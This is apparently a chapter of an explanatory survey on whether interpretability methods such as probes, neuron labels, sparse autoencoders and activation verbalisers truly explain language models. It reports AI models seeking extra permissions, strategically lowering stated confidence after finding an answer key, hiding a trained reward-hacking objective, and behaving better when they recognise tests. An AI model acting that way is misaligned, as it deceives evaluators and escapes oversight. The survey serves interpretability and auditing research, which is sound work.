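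In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a model's own answers to trivia questions were correct. Because an ordinary probe can do this partly from the answer's length or style, they added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was right. They paired correct and wrong answers equally often with each word, so neither the answer's style nor the added word alone could predict the label.

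In three models with two to three billion parameters, these probes scored between 0.69 and 0.76 on new questions from the same collection. On two other collections, they scored 0.68 to 0.74 and 0.57 to 0.68. They outperformed ordinary probes in five of these six transfers, but the ordinary probes also read a different token, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The scores are far below those for sentences about cities. This would make sense if the models treat many of their wrong answers as true, because an internal state that tracks what the model treats as true would not reveal those errors.

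Small nonlinear probes did better than linear ones in most cases, and Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal. The labels may partly explain this difference, because whether the added word is right depends on the combination of the word and the answer. If the activations stored the two separately, only a nonlinear probe could combine them, even if the answer's correctness lay along a single direction.

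Bhandari and colleagues also applied the probes to plain answers, without "True" or "False" added at the end. The probes still worked on Gemma, but were near chance on Llama and not significantly better than chance on Qwen. In those two models, the probes may depend on a comparison the model makes only when it reads "True" or "False" after an answer, rather than on a mark it attaches to the answer as it writes.

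## Explanations in words, and why they feel like understanding

Most people learn about the inside of a model from sentences such as "this neuron responds to Paris," "that feature represents security risks," or "the model is thinking about cats." Language models can now write thousands of these sentences. Each one is a claim about what an activation stands for, so it has to meet the same conditions as a claim based on a probe. But a sentence that names something familiar is easy to accept, and researchers often check only whether it fits inputs like those used to write it.

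### How researchers write and score a label

An MLP contains thousands of hidden units called neurons, and each neuron's activation at a given token is a single number. To label a neuron, a researcher runs the model on a lot of text, finds the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, and asks a person or another language model what those passages have in common. If the passages mention the Louvre, the Seine and the Eiffel Tower, the label might be "Paris".

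Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 read the passages that most activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote a label. It then used only the label to guess the neuron's activation at each token of some passages. The score was essentially the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, so 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation and 0 means the label doesn't help predict it. GPT-4's labels accounted for more than half the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

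A low score shows that a label is poor or incomplete, but the meaning of a high score depends on the passages in the test. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of a million passages. The 100 that activate it most strongly are about Paris, and the other 900 are about fashion. Someone who reads only the top 100 will label the neuron "Paris". A common test gives a judge the label and 100 test passages, and asks the judge to predict whether the neuron fires on each one. The table shows how this label would score, and how the label "European capitals" would score for a second neuron that fires only on passages about Paris. In this example, random passages almost never mention any of these subjects.

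| Neuron fires on | Label | Test passages | Judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris strongly, fashion weakly | Paris | 50 strongest, 50 random | about 100 |
| Paris strongly, fashion weakly | Paris | 50 from all that activate it, 50 random | about 55 |
| Paris only | European capitals | 50 on Paris, 50 random | about 100 |
| Paris only | European capitals | 50 on Paris, 50 on other capitals | 50 |

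The first label is too narrow and the second is too broad, but both look perfect when the test compares top passages with random ones. A researcher has to sample weaker activations to find the first mistake and choose passages near the label's boundary to find the second.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran stricter tests on GPT-4's neuron labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether a neuron fired on all and only the text its label described, and whether changing the neuron affected the model's use of the concept. Even the labels with GPT-4's highest confidence scores had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on the model's use of the concept.

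A label can also describe a neuron's inputs correctly but leave out its effect on the model's output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in one that asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An existing automated label, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects when judged only by its inputs, even though it promotes the same word in both cases.

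### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

Many researchers concluded that neurons were too mixed to label and turned to sparse autoencoders. For an activation h, a basic version computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where each entry of f is the strength of one feature, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises feature activity, so most features are zero for any given input. Neither term refers to concepts or to what the model does with h. The researcher or a language model adds the concepts later by reading each feature's top passages.

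The label can therefore contain information that comes only from the labeller. If the top passages all happen to be false sentences about African capitals, a labeller who checks the facts may write "false claims about Africa", even if the feature responds only to short sentences about African cities, true or false. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a survey of interpretability methods for general readers, describes how features became less clear on closer inspection. A feature that researchers took to mean "God" might also activate on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection.

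People can misjudge a feature's role even when its label is accurate. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to study cases where its model Claude Mythos Preview acted too aggressively, for instance by trying to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active in these cases, and the model became more aggressive when Anthropic suppressed them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model had been using these features in thoughts such as "This is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it." Someone who knew only the labels and that the features were active might have concluded that they drove the behaviour.

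### Tools that turn activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language instead of listing features. An activation oracle, also called an activation verbaliser, is a language model that takes another model's activation as part of its input and answers questions about it. Training rewards correct answers about the context, such as what text the other model was reading, or about that model's situation, such as a hidden instruction. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed a general version in *Activation Oracles*.

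Because training rewards correct answers, the oracle may use anything that helps it produce them, including what it already knows. The imaginary model from the first section treats "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as true. Suppose a researcher gives an oracle the activation for this sentence and asks where the model places Bissau. If the oracle can read only the name "Bissau" from the activation, it may answer "Guinea-Bissau" from its own knowledge of geography. That is where Bissau is, but it would be the wrong answer because the model places the city in Congo. Training on questions the model gets right would reward this shortcut.

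In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues studied interpreters, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. They found that interpreters could succeed on popular benchmarks without access to those activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected what the interpreter knew instead of what the model under study knew.

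Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformer activations also determine the input text, so an oracle could in principle recover the prompt from them and base its answer on the prompt. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing whether we learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from reading the prompt. For an oracle, this would mean comparing it with a language model that gets the same question and the full prompt but no activation.

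A case from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview shows why this comparison matters. The model had accidentally found an answer key. The verbaliser's text described it as deciding to give the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious", and the model did answer that way. The answer supports the description of the model's confidence, if the text came from an activation before the answer. It is weaker evidence for the motive, which any reader told about the answer key might have guessed. A better test would be to change the part of the activation that supposedly carries the motive and check whether the stated confidence changes.

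A natural-language autoencoder has a different training objective. One model, V, turns an activation into text, and another, R, tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Ignoring details that vary between versions, training reduces

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This gives some protection that an oracle lacks, because a text that leaves out most of what is in h should produce a poor reconstruction. But the loss applies to the text as a whole, so if R can reconstruct h from three of V's four sentences, the fourth can be invented without raising the loss much. Researchers can check for this by deleting or altering one sentence at a time to see whether the reconstruction gets worse.

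V can also add facts without making the reconstruction worse. It might describe the activation for "Bissau" as "the capital of Guinea-Bissau". R can identify the city from that phrase and reconstruct much of the vector, whether or not the model has learned what country the city is in. The description would make the reconstruction worse only for the part of the activation that depended on the model's mistake, and that part may be small. The loss also doesn't require words to keep their usual meanings, so V and R could develop a private code. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only that the text carries the information in h, which is the first of the five conditions, and not that later layers use it.

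### Meanings that change with the text

All these methods depend on which text researchers run through the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used sentences from four collections: Quora questions, pairs of questions and possible answers, Wikipedia, and books. For a given neuron in BERT, the sentences that activated it most strongly in one collection often shared an obvious pattern, while those in another collection shared a different one. A researcher who used only one collection could have been confident of a label that didn't fit the sentences from another.

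They traced this to two causes. Similar sentences have nearby activations, so they form clusters, and each collection covers only a small part of the space of possible sentences. The sentences that activate a neuron most come from whichever cluster lies furthest in its direction, so they resemble one another even if the neuron doesn't encode what they share. A second collection has different clusters, so its top sentences share something else. The same happened for arbitrary combinations of neurons, as one would expect if the patterns came largely from the clusters.

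The finding shows that a clear pattern in one collection of text is weak evidence of what a neuron means in general. BERT's neurons might still have consistent meanings. A broader description might cover all four patterns, and looking at what a neuron adds to the output might reveal a shared function, as it did for the "John" neuron. testingthewaters would like to see labels tested on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. Someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations needs labels that hold on such text.

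### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map explains an image classifier's answer by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. The simplest version measures how much a slight change to each individual pixel would change the score for the chosen class. For a picture of a bird, the map may outline the bird, and people readily conclude that the network recognised it by its shape.

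Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. If a saliency map shows what the network has learned, it should change when the weights are randomised. Simple gradient maps and maps from a method called Grad-CAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same when the layers nearest the output were random. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training examples. These networks could only guess on new images, but some methods still produced maps that looked much like those for a properly trained network. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects in an image without having learned anything about them.

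Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) later questioned the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They showed that a map of uninformative noise can do very well on it, because noise changes completely whenever the weights do. They also showed that after the upper layers are randomized, units with large activations in the layers that remain trained are still likely to influence the output strongly, so some similarity between the maps is to be expected. The check can still expose a method that ignores the upper layers, but passing it doesn't show that a map is faithful, and researchers shouldn't rank methods by how much their maps change.

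Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some trained on text and some with random weights. They then had a language model label the features and scored the labels automatically. In many settings, the labels for the random models' features scored about as well as those for the trained models' features.

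The reason is probably the same as for the probe that read sentiment from a random BERT. Different words still have different activations in a random network, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Paris", and a label for that feature will predict its activations very well. Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that trained models also have more abstract features, which an average score doesn't reflect. Heap and colleagues accept that the scores are useful, but recommend comparing them with scores for random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

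In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used trained language models but made parts of the autoencoders random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Both kinds were applied to the same trained models, so the abstractness of trained models' features can't explain the similar scores. Readable features are therefore poor evidence that training an autoencoder recovers the model's own units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that saliency methods, probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

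### Why a poor explanation can be satisfying

None of this would do much harm if people could tell when they hadn't understood something. Rozenblit and Keil tested whether they can in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. After writing a step-by-step account of how some of the devices work, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, for procedures, and for the plots of films.

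They suggest that people can easily check whether they know a country's capital, but rarely have to fully explain how a lock works. People also mistake knowing what a device's parts are for knowing how the parts work together, and the illusion was stronger for devices with many visible parts. Neuron labels may have a similar effect. A list of neurons for Paris, France and capital cities seems to explain how a model answers a geography question, even though it omits the steps from those neurons to the answer.

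In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues studied the appeal of irrelevant detail. Participants read explanations of findings, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this was that people have trouble switching to another point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the logic.

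The 81 people without special training rated explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they gave the bad explanations clearly negative ratings, but slightly positive ones when the explanations mentioned the brain. Students in a neuroscience course showed a similar effect, while 48 experts did not. In *The Seductive Allure is a Reductive Allure* (2016), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found that, beyond neuroscience, people also preferred explanations that included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. If this extends to AI, an account of a chatbot's answer may seem better just because it mentions neurons or features.

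User studies of machine learning tools provide similar evidence. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two popular tools that show how much each input contributed to a prediction. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which about 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw a simple model and its formula were better at predicting its outputs. But they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, such as on an apartment with an unusual layout, apparently because the extra information distracted them. The formula described the model exactly, so even an accurate explanation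 can make people worse at finding a model's errors.

### Hypotheses that could turn out false

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue for stricter standards. Their complaint about heatmaps is part of a wider argument that researchers too often treat an intuition as a finding. They want researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses and specify in advance which results would refute them.

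One of their two case studies is single neurons, and the other is saliency maps. Many researchers had looked for neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, such as dogs, on the assumption that a network relies on them to recognise that class. This selectivity is easy to measure:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A value of 1 means that the neuron responds to one class only, and 0 means that it responds to all classes equally.

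In a related paper, *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested the assumption by adding a term to the training loss that discouraged selectivity. In one network, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. In another, reducing it raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. Networks therefore don't need very selective neurons to classify images well. A network trained in the usual way might still use its selective neurons, and testing that would require ablation.

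The same approach turns the label "Paris" into a testable claim. The neuron should fire on new passages about Paris, but not on similar ones about Lyon or on the name Paris Hilton. If the label is also supposed to describe what the neuron does, ablating the neuron should lower the probability of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" without affecting the probability of "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in". The researcher would decide beforehand how large a change counts. If ablation doesn't lower the probability of "Paris", a backup neuron might have taken over.

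### Cammarata's essay and the dispute over it

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata took part in the early work on neuron labels at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an AI company. Landymore reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

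The essay argues against superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely interfere. If the theory is right, we learn almost nothing from what a neuron responds to, and researchers first have to separate the mixture with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata argues that the main evidence for the theory had ordinary causes. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had seemed interpretable. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were interpretable.

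For language models, the essay gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and roughly 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

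Whether a neuron seems to do one job or several depends on what we count as one thing. The essay describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization and counts its results as related, while someone who saw only the finished neuron might count several jobs. Researchers had also long cited an image neuron that responded to both cats and cars as an example of superposition. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata attributes both responses to a V shape that cats and cars share.

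This may be right, but almost any two things have something in common, so finding a shared property afterwards isn't enough. The V-shape account predicts that the neuron will fire on V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars. Recursive generalization predicts that copies of a model saved during training will show each new job developing from an earlier one. Cammarata reports that this pattern has held in every case examined so far.

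In November, Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its MLPs. AI agents ran experiments on the model's neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage when the alternative was random text. As the Paris example shows, a label that is too broad can also score well on such a test.

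Two other results are harder to dismiss. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and then replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that they estimated a replacement could repair. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement would lower it by 0.08, the simulated activations would lower it by about 0.058. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised a neuron's top passages would be unlikely to make this possible.

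They concentrate on strong activations because the weak ones seem to matter little. When they removed the weakest 92.2% in the selected experts for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if each neuron becomes easy to describe, a full account of one prediction involves more neurons in the larger models. This doesn't test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

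The critics quoted in *Media Monitor* mostly dispute the conclusions drawn from legible neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a coauthor of the 2023 paper that found GPT-4's labels unreliable, said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

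Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neuron poles whose function someone can describe. Hilton is asking how much of a model's behavior people can explain, which also requires knowing how the neurons work together. The Goodfire experiments address part of Potts's complaint, since they go well beyond a hunch about individual neurons. They do less to address Hilton's, because recovering the effect of one neuron at a time doesn't show that anyone can explain an answer that depends on thousands of them.

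A third standard is usefulness. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His team had already moved away from reverse-engineering whole models, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025, and now measures progress by its success on practical problems. By that standard, neurons do fairly well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) chose neurons by the passages that activated them most, their automated labels and their effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods.

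For claims about facts, how neurons combine matters most. In their first paper, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which supports Cammarata's view of single neurons. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A researcher studying the imaginary model might correctly label its neurons for West Africa, capital cities and Congo, but would still have to work out how they combine before concluding that the model places Bissau in Congo.

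## Tests with a known answer, and cases where nobody has one

Researchers have no answer key for explanations of what an ordinary language model computes, so they also test their methods on networks or questions for which they already know the answer. A method that fails such a test is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. Passing gives some reason to trust the method, and the reason is stronger the more closely the test resembles the cases people care about.

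### Networks that contain a known algorithm

In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if not, and an attention head then averages the marks. After the tokens x, a, x, x, the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the average is 0.75. The compiler determines where the network computes each number, so a researcher can check whether an interpretability method finds the marks in the MLP and the average in the attention head.

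Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so a method might succeed only because nothing overlaps. For *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues instead trained networks to contain a chosen algorithm. They assigned each step to one part of a transformer. During training they swapped activations between inputs and adjusted the weights until the network's output matched the algorithm's output after the same swap. They also penalised parts with no assigned step for affecting the output. The resulting weights look more like those of a normally trained network, but the researchers still know which part carries out each step.

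These networks are most useful for exposing bad methods. If a method can't find a two-step program in a small transformer, there is little reason to trust its results on a model with billions of weights. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on large models, because the test networks are small and each performs one narrow task. InterpBench's answer key is also not fully conclusive. Its training ensures that the chosen algorithm passes the swap test, but Méloux and colleagues found XOR networks in which two different algorithms passed that test perfectly. A method that finds a different algorithm from the planted one could therefore also be describing the network correctly.

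### Benchmarks that score interventions

Other tests use ordinary language models and take their answer key from facts the models already know. Huang, Wu and colleagues did this in *RAVEL* (2024) with facts about cities, people and other entities. Suppose a method claims to have found the part of the activation for "Paris" that carries the city's country. The researcher replaces that part with the corresponding part from a run on "Tokyo". The model should now say that Paris is in Japan, but it should still say that people in Paris speak French. The benchmark averages the two results:

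score = ½ (share of target answers that change as intended + share of other answers that stay the same)

Replacing the whole activation would carry over everything about Tokyo, so it would do well on the first part and badly on the second, scoring about 0.5. Changing nothing would also score about 0.5. To score much higher, a method must separate the country from everything else the model associates with the city. The best method in the study was a version of DAS (the search for directions that produce the intended outputs) trained on both goals at once.

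*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, has two parts. The first scores methods on finding the components a model needs for a task, and the second on finding where the model stores a particular variable. In the second part, DAS again did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons. This result is a useful check on the claim that features with readable labels are the units the model computes with.

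These benchmarks use ordinary models, so their results don't have to be extrapolated from a toy network. But their answer keys specify only what the model should output after an edit, not how it normally produces its output. DAS searches for directions that give the specified outputs, so this kind of scoring favours it. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can find a direction that works only by activating a dormant pathway. Testing on new inputs doesn't rule this out, because the pathway may respond to them in the same way. A high score is therefore good evidence that an edit controls one fact without disturbing others, but weaker evidence that the model ordinarily stores the fact where the edit was made.

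### Models with a planted secret

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and another group tries to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, even at the user's expense. Reward models are the networks that predict human preferences in RLHF. The researchers first trained the model on documents that described invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to avoid admitting why.

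Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result shows that access helped. But the successful teams questioned the model and searched its training data as well as using sparse autoencoders, so the result doesn't show how much of their success came from reading activations.

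Later studies replaced the human teams with AI agents, so researchers can run the same audit with and without a given tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used an automated benchmark of this kind. Agents equipped with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, did better than the baselines at investigating an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

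It is unclear how well results on models with planted secrets predict success on ordinary models, because a planted secret can be unusually easy to detect. In one series of experiments, researchers fine-tuned models to keep a secret word. A successful strategy was to look at which concepts were active at the token that opens the assistant's reply and pick out any that had not appeared in the conversation. This works because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in the activations that do not come from the prompt. The fine-tuning method also affects how easily tools find the secret, so the same tool can look good or bad depending on the test model.

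### Predictions checked by rerunning the model

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users, edits the prompt, and runs the model again to see whether the behaviour changes. The rerun's result serves as the answer key.

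In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigators renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. When the prompt included only the function, the error rate was about 93%, so the surrounding code was not the cause.

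For the evaluation, CHIVE first had the target model answer each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for surprising behaviour and wrote a yes-or-no question to define it, such as whether a reply misstates the range. An agent also based on Claude Opus 4.6 ran about 10 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt and 30 new replies, and another model answered that same question for every reply. Finally, a judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues kept only investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

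They used only the measured outcomes, not these explanations, because an explanation can sound convincing and still miss part of the cause. They turned the outcomes into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it had changed the rate by no more than 15. They left out anything in between. Each investigation supplied up to two true and two false claims. The false claims were hard to dismiss because the investigating agent had thought them plausible enough to test.

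The wording of a claim could have revealed its answer, so Karvonen and colleagues had a model describe the edits without access to their effects. They also removed claims with vague causes, claims whose results did not recur when another agent made the described edit, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

An AI agent then had to predict whether each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. With an activation oracle, the agent chose a stretch of the conversation and asked a question about it. With a natural-language autoencoder, it chose up to 32 tokens and received a description of the activation at each one. With a sparse autoencoder, it received the labels of the 15 most active features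 at each chosen token. The agent could not edit prompts or activations, because it could then have run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

The table shows the AUROC scores for three different models in the role of predictor.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
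| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of requests allowed and the number of tokens shown. With Opus 4.8, the differences from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions and settings for each tool, without success. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for the full set of claims before filtering.

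### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did use the tools' output. The descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder changed Opus 4.8's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". These changes lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

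The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated information the predictor already had from the conversation. Adding them to the baseline prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001.

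A description may be right about an activation and still mislead the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked Gemma about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting eliminated the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder produced text about famous streamers at these tokens. A streamer called xQc exists, so Gemma may well have represented famous streamers there. But the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen the name because the streamer was famous, and that changing the default would make no difference. It lowered its probability for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

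The study is informative because it compares the natural-language autoencoder with a predictor that reads only the conversation. Without that comparison, an AUROC of 0.808 would have looked like a success for the autoencoder. But a capable reader can do as well without the tool, so the score is no evidence that the tool revealed anything. The same concern applies to published case studies in which a tool's output fits the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

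One possible defence is that these tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The researchers described each behaviour without its cause to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are few, and people who know the answer may unintentionally give hints when they write a description. But the result suggests that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than coming up with them.

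The study tests whether activation readings help predict behaviour, not whether they describe the activations correctly. Nobody knows how high a predictor could score, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the model. The ban on interventions also excluded patching and steering, which provide the best evidence that a model uses a piece of information. Within these limits, the results apply to ordinary models better than those of an auditing game, because the behaviours arose in ordinary models on mostly real prompts.

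A post that accompanied the paper, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, applies the results to system cards, the reports in which developers describe tests of a new model. Anthropic's system cards have included claims such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Such a claim is reassuring only if it implies that the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. The post recommends treating causal claims like this as suggestive when they rest on activation readings, and stating which evidence came from the tool used to read the activations and which was already visible in the conversation.

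### Judging explanations by their usefulness

If researchers can't check an explanation directly, they can still test whether it helps them with a task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and using the simplest method that works.

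The team came to this view through its work with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder with few active features could reconstruct activations. Scores improved, but nobody could say what a given level of error meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that probes built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false.

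Its main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with this recognition and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They could conclude that the 0% figure was too low without needing to know exactly what the direction represented.

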